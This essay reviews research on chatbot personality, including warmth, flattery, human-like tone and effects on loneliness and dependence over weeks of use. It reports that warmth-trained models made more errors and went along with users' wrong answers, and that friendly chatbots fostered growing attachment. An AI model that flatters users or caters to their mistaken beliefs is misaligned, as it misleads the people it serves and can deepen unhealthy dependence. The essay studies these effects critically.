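In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. People who chose the flattering chatbot and people who chose the challenging one seem to have wanted different things from the conversation. The first group was more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while the second was more likely to say that their choice gave the most objective advice.

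### Whether warmth costs accuracy

A model can be warm without flattering the user, just as a kind friend can still tell you that you are wrong. Developers have openly aimed for warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's aim of making its models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's aim of a "warm relationship" with users.

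To test whether a warmer style makes models less accurate, researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then compared each model with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

| Subject of the questions | Average rise in error rate |
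|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and training for warmth raised them by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for ordinary questions.

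Fine-tuning alone does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, their error rates changed little or fell. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points.

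The models learned from example replies, not from raters' choices, so the study does not show that rewarding warmth would have the same effect. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. If some rewrites softened a correction as well as the tone, the models may have learned to do the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. All five models date from 2024, and newer training methods may handle the conflict better.

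### Whether people want human-like wording

Human-likeness has a weaker claim to be a goal, since See and colleagues' early chatbots had already shown that people can enjoy talking to something they take to be a machine. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested whether people prefer replies that sound human. They scored each reply by how much more probable GPT-2 found it as the words of a person than as the words of a thing:

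human-like tone = log [P(reply after "He said" or "She said") / P(reply after "It said")]

"Hello!" gets a positive score and a piece of computer code a negative one.

Across five preference datasets, preferred replies sounded slightly less human than rejected ones. The largest gap was about 4%, in the PRISM data. For greetings in PRISM, the preferred replies sounded 3% more human, but this difference was not statistically significant.

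These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tone. In one example, a user asked how to change some code. The rejected reply cheerfully promised to help, while the preferred reply explained how to do it. The friendlier reply may have lost because it contained no answer. In addition, one of the five datasets consists of judgments by AI rather than people.

The researchers ran a better test by training a Llama model to sound less human and having people compare its replies with the original model's. People preferred the less human-like reply for 40% of 500 prompts and the original for 36%, a difference of about one standard error. Some people liked the original model for being friendly, while others found it too friendly, and one objected to an AI implying that it was sorry when it had no feelings. The result may be nearly even because two groups of people had opposite tastes.

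### A month with a friendly chatbot

Most preference data record what people think after one reply or one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of longer use. They created versions of a Llama model that differed in how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity called a steering vector. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user's life, while the others were cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

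The table gives the difference between the friendly and cold versions. Ratings are out of 100, and health is in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
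| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 (not significant) |

A developer who asked people after one session would find an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month. People also found moderately friendly versions more engaging than the friendliest one, so even their immediate reactions don't support making a chatbot as human-like as possible.

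Kirk and colleagues see falling enjoyment combined with growing attachment as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would come to want it more while liking it less. The estimate relies on trends in people's own ratings, not a clinical diagnosis. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The result for wellbeing is firmer, because the confidence intervals rule out all but small average effects in either direction. But a month may be too short for larger effects to appear, and a few people could have been badly affected even if the average effect was small.

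In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) report another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. People given an expressive voice version used it for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

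Participants decided how long to talk, however, so growing loneliness may have caused the longer chats. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less dependent than those using text. But the voice affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal usage undoes part of the random assignment. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helped or harmed people overall.

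Studies of companion apps have found less loneliness in the short term but lower wellbeing with sustained use. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily chat during a week-long experiment, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, of whom 439 answered again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with other people. Both results could be right, because a chat may relieve loneliness for an evening without improving someone's life over a year. But the second study did not assign people to use the app, and nearly two-thirds of the participants did not answer the second survey.

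### Who decides what serves the user

The same chatbot may help one person and harm another. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effects of AI companions depend on who uses them and how. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, reports that the same systems intensified people's existing emotions, with good results for some and bad results for others.

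Defenders of engagement can reasonably reply that an adult who enjoys a flattering companion may know exactly what it is and still want it. A developer who decides that this person would be better off with a more formal chatbot needs a standard for "better", and people may disagree about that standard as much as they disagree about replies. OpenAI came to think that its expert testers had noticed something its users had missed. But if testers could always overrule users, the tastes of a few people would replace those of many.

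In some cases, a reply can be judged by the user's own aim. Someone who asks for a flight wants a seat, and someone who asks a medical question wants a correct answer. A reply that doesn't provide these is worse, however much the person liked it. Extreme dependence may be another fairly clear case. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, uses simulated conversations in which the user withdraws from other people and becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot. The paper argues that encouraging this is wrong whatever one's position in the debate about companion chatbots.

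Advice about a quarrel is harder to judge, because people disagree about when someone ought to apologise. A developer could ask the user a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice. The user would still be judging by their own values, but would know more about what happened. The test would be imperfect, since a user the chatbot had persuaded not to apologise might never find out that an apology could have saved the friendship.

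Developers can also let people choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI said it would by offering several defaults. This respects differences in taste without requiring raters to agree. But if people choose after a first conversation, they do so when a friendly chatbot has its greatest advantage, according to evidence from Kirk and colleagues. Asking them again after a few weeks would show whether they still want the same personality.
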